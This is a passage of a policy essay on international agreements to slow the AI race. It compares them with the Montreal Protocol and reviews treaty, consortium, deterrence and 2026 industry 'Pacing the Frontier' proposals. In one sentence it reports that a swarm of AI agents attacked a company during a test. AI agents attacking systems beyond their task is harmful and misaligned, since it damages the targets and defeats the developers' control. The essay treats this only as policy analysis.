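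- **The worst offender matters more.** Damage to the ozone layer depends on total emissions, so a treaty that covers 90% of them removes most of the damage. One reckless AI developer might be enough to cause a disaster.
- **Time.** CFC-11 cheating went on for years and delayed recovery slightly. A secret AI project might do irreversible harm before anyone detected it.
- **Detection.** Instruments can measure CFCs in the air. Inspectors could find large data centres and track chips, but better algorithms leave no comparable trace.
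- **The likely outsiders.** Montreal's members included the largest producers. If the United States or China stayed out of an AI treaty, the members would be threatening the states whose trade they need most.

Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warned that trade restrictions strong enough to enforce a climate treaty might lack credibility and legitimacy. He instead recommended separate but linked agreements for individual gases. An equivalent for AI might have separate agreements on reporting incidents, protecting models from theft and preventing help with biological weapons, so that disagreement over one would not block the others. None of these agreements would limit the pace of the race.

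### Four proposals for restraining AI

The most detailed treaty text comes from the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks superintelligent AI is likely to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ computing operations, about a twentieth of what outside analysts estimate for GPT-4, and monitor runs above 10²². Members would track AI chips, keep all but small clusters in declared facilities, and prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer. The team accepts that governments do not yet have the political will for this, and that better algorithms could make runs below the limit dangerous.

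The two states best able to win the race would bear most of the loss, and each would have to be confident that the other was not cheating. Other states would gain safety and lose relatively little, but would depend on the two leaders to keep the agreement going.

Plans led by middle powers start with states that have little chance of winning the race. Britain's current plan is the clearest example. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails for the compact: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and keeping AI out of the hands of bad actors. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish proposed standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami, and Burnham has offered its expertise to other countries.

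The institute gives Britain some influence. Its budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. But its expertise can only inform a coalition, not force anyone to join, and Burnham has not named any penalties. Middle powers have stronger means. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan and South Korea produce most of those chips and their memory. Governments could slow everyone's AI development, including that of both leading states, by restricting these exports, but they would risk American or Chinese retaliation and the loss of important industries.

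States could replace rival projects with a single shared one instead of restraining them. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a consortium that would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI, while its members enforced a moratorium on everyone else. Members would have less reason to race because they would share the benefits. But the project would concentrate the most dangerous systems in one place, so whoever controlled the consortium would have many of the powers of a dominant enforcer. Hausenloy and colleagues did not address whether governments would accept such a moratorium.

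Mutual deterrence requires the least agreement. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a form of it called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which each state stands ready to sabotage a rival's bid for dominance. Each state has a large private reason to do so, which avoids second-order free riding. But the arrangement is a poor defence against accidents, because states motivated by fear of a rival's dominance would have less reason to sabotage a careless project that was not close to winning. A state that misjudged another's progress could also start a war.

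| Proposal | Who decides | Who pays | Who could defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | A coalition led by the United States and China | Mainly the leading developers, which give up large training runs | Either leader in secret, or a state that stays outside |
| Manchester Compact | G20 governments, by consensus | Not yet settled; Britain supplies testing expertise | Any signatory, since the plan has no penalties so far |
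| Joint project | The consortium's member states | Members, which fund it and give up their own projects | A member with a secret project, or one that seizes the joint one |
| Mutual deterrence | Each rival separately | Each rival, which also bears the risk of war | Any state that can hide or protect its project |

### Moves towards joint restraint in 2026

In 2026 the leading developers asked for a coalition themselves. On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed slowing the rate at which AI capabilities improve, so that safety work could keep up. "Pacing the Frontier" is also the name of an open letter to which the essay links. Amodei said that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. His plan has three steps:

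1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

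Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that, within nine hours, the four largest developers had endorsed a slower pace. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. The endorsements did not amount to a joint limit. Elon Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*).

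Evaluators inside a company work somewhat like Sigmund and colleagues' punishment pool. They cost something even when nothing goes wrong, and everyone can see which companies have not admitted them. Unlike the pool, they do not impose fines. They can expose a company that breaks its promises, but someone else has to punish it.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had started working with such evaluators. He also outlined a law covering the whole industry, which would require risk assessments, independent tests and embedded evaluators, and limit the speed of development. He suggested a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next one. Anthropic also postponed the initial training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, though smaller-scale research continued, according to UA.News' *OpenAI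 and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence.

Two days later Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report, found that eleven weeks of such appeals had produced no new laws or real enforcement. Companies had signed a voluntary White House accord in the meantime, but it does not limit the pace of development. The companies were asking for an enforcer, but the most likely one was unwilling to take on the role.

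Talks between the United States and China made more progress than the laws did, but on narrower questions. In May, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start a government dialogue on AI, according to the AFP report in TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. In late September they agreed to create a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. At a Council on Foreign Relations panel, the former American official Chris McGuire said the summit's modest results might already be close to the most that US-China relations allow.

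By 11 November the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was describing the dialogue as established. He expected it to include exchanges on testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports the main result in its title. A rule about who makes military decisions does not affect how fast either country develops AI.

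At the same meeting of Pacific leaders, Trump opposed any global regulation that might hold the technology back, while Xi called for joint work on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Days earlier, the United States had tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI technology. A country can restrict a rival and still discuss shared safety with it, but the restrictions give China a reason to suspect that any limit on the pace of AI would serve to preserve the American lead.

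The incident channel could still be useful. Each side would give up little, and both would gain if neither mistook an AI accident for an attack. But their agreement to the channel would be weak evidence that they would accept a restraint that made them give up more, since Barrett's result suggests that states agree most easily to measures that change the least.

### Coalitions that serve their own members

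An agreement among leading developers can both reduce risk and protect their position. The yeast suppressor *wtf18-2* similarly protects only the spores that carry it. A slowdown that keeps the current leaders ahead could save them the expense of competing, while newcomers would face obstacles the leaders never had.

Critics made this charge within days. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objected to letting the industry police itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that an antitrust lawsuit went further, claiming that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI had illegally agreed to slow AI development, which could harm their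 paying subscribers. The claim is unproven, but agreements between rivals to produce less are suspect under competition law, whatever the motive. Amodei himself wrote that some useful forms of coordination would need government help for legal reasons.

Rules can also favour large companies without any secret agreement. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, called Amodei's proposed law "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control. He argued that audits and evaluators are fixed costs. If they cost $50 million a year, for example, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, but half for one that earns $100 million.

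A law could exempt small developers, and Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly argued for fewer obstacles for companies that are not at the frontier. A company would then face the full cost of complying just as it became a serious competitor. Exempt companies might also build dangerous systems, and safety advocates worry in particular about small models that anyone can download and modify. Lowering barriers for newcomers therefore reduces safety somewhat, even if nobody has a selfish motive.

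The same problem arises between countries. Amodei wants democracies to slow down together while still restricting sales of advanced chips to China, so that China does not overtake them. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to "exclude China from the global AI governance system". From China's position, the plan resembles the vote in which nine states take 2.7 from the tenth. China would still gain if the slowdown prevented a disaster, but it would have less reason to join or to believe what the members say about the danger.

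The Montreal Protocol's trade measures harmed countries outside the treaty, but those countries could escape the measures by following its rules, and a fund helped poorer countries do so. An AI coalition that offered China access to chips in return for verified limits would be closer to that model than one that denied it chips permanently. But China could use the chips to break those limits, so the offer would be much riskier than reopening trade in refrigerators.

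How much the members give up under the rules is also some evidence of their motives. Delaying a flagship model by six weeks is a real sacrifice for a company that had just gone public, but it is a short delay compared with the extra year or two that Amodei thought would greatly reduce the risk. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, regards even the best current safety practices as far from adequate. If he is right, a pace that the leading companies find acceptable would still be too fast for everyone else.

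Many of the people who would lose most from a disaster live in countries without a leading AI developer, and so far they have had little part in these agreements. China has called for the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. Britain's G20 plan would also include states with no stake in winning the race, but the G20 works by consensus, so the United States could block any limit it opposed.
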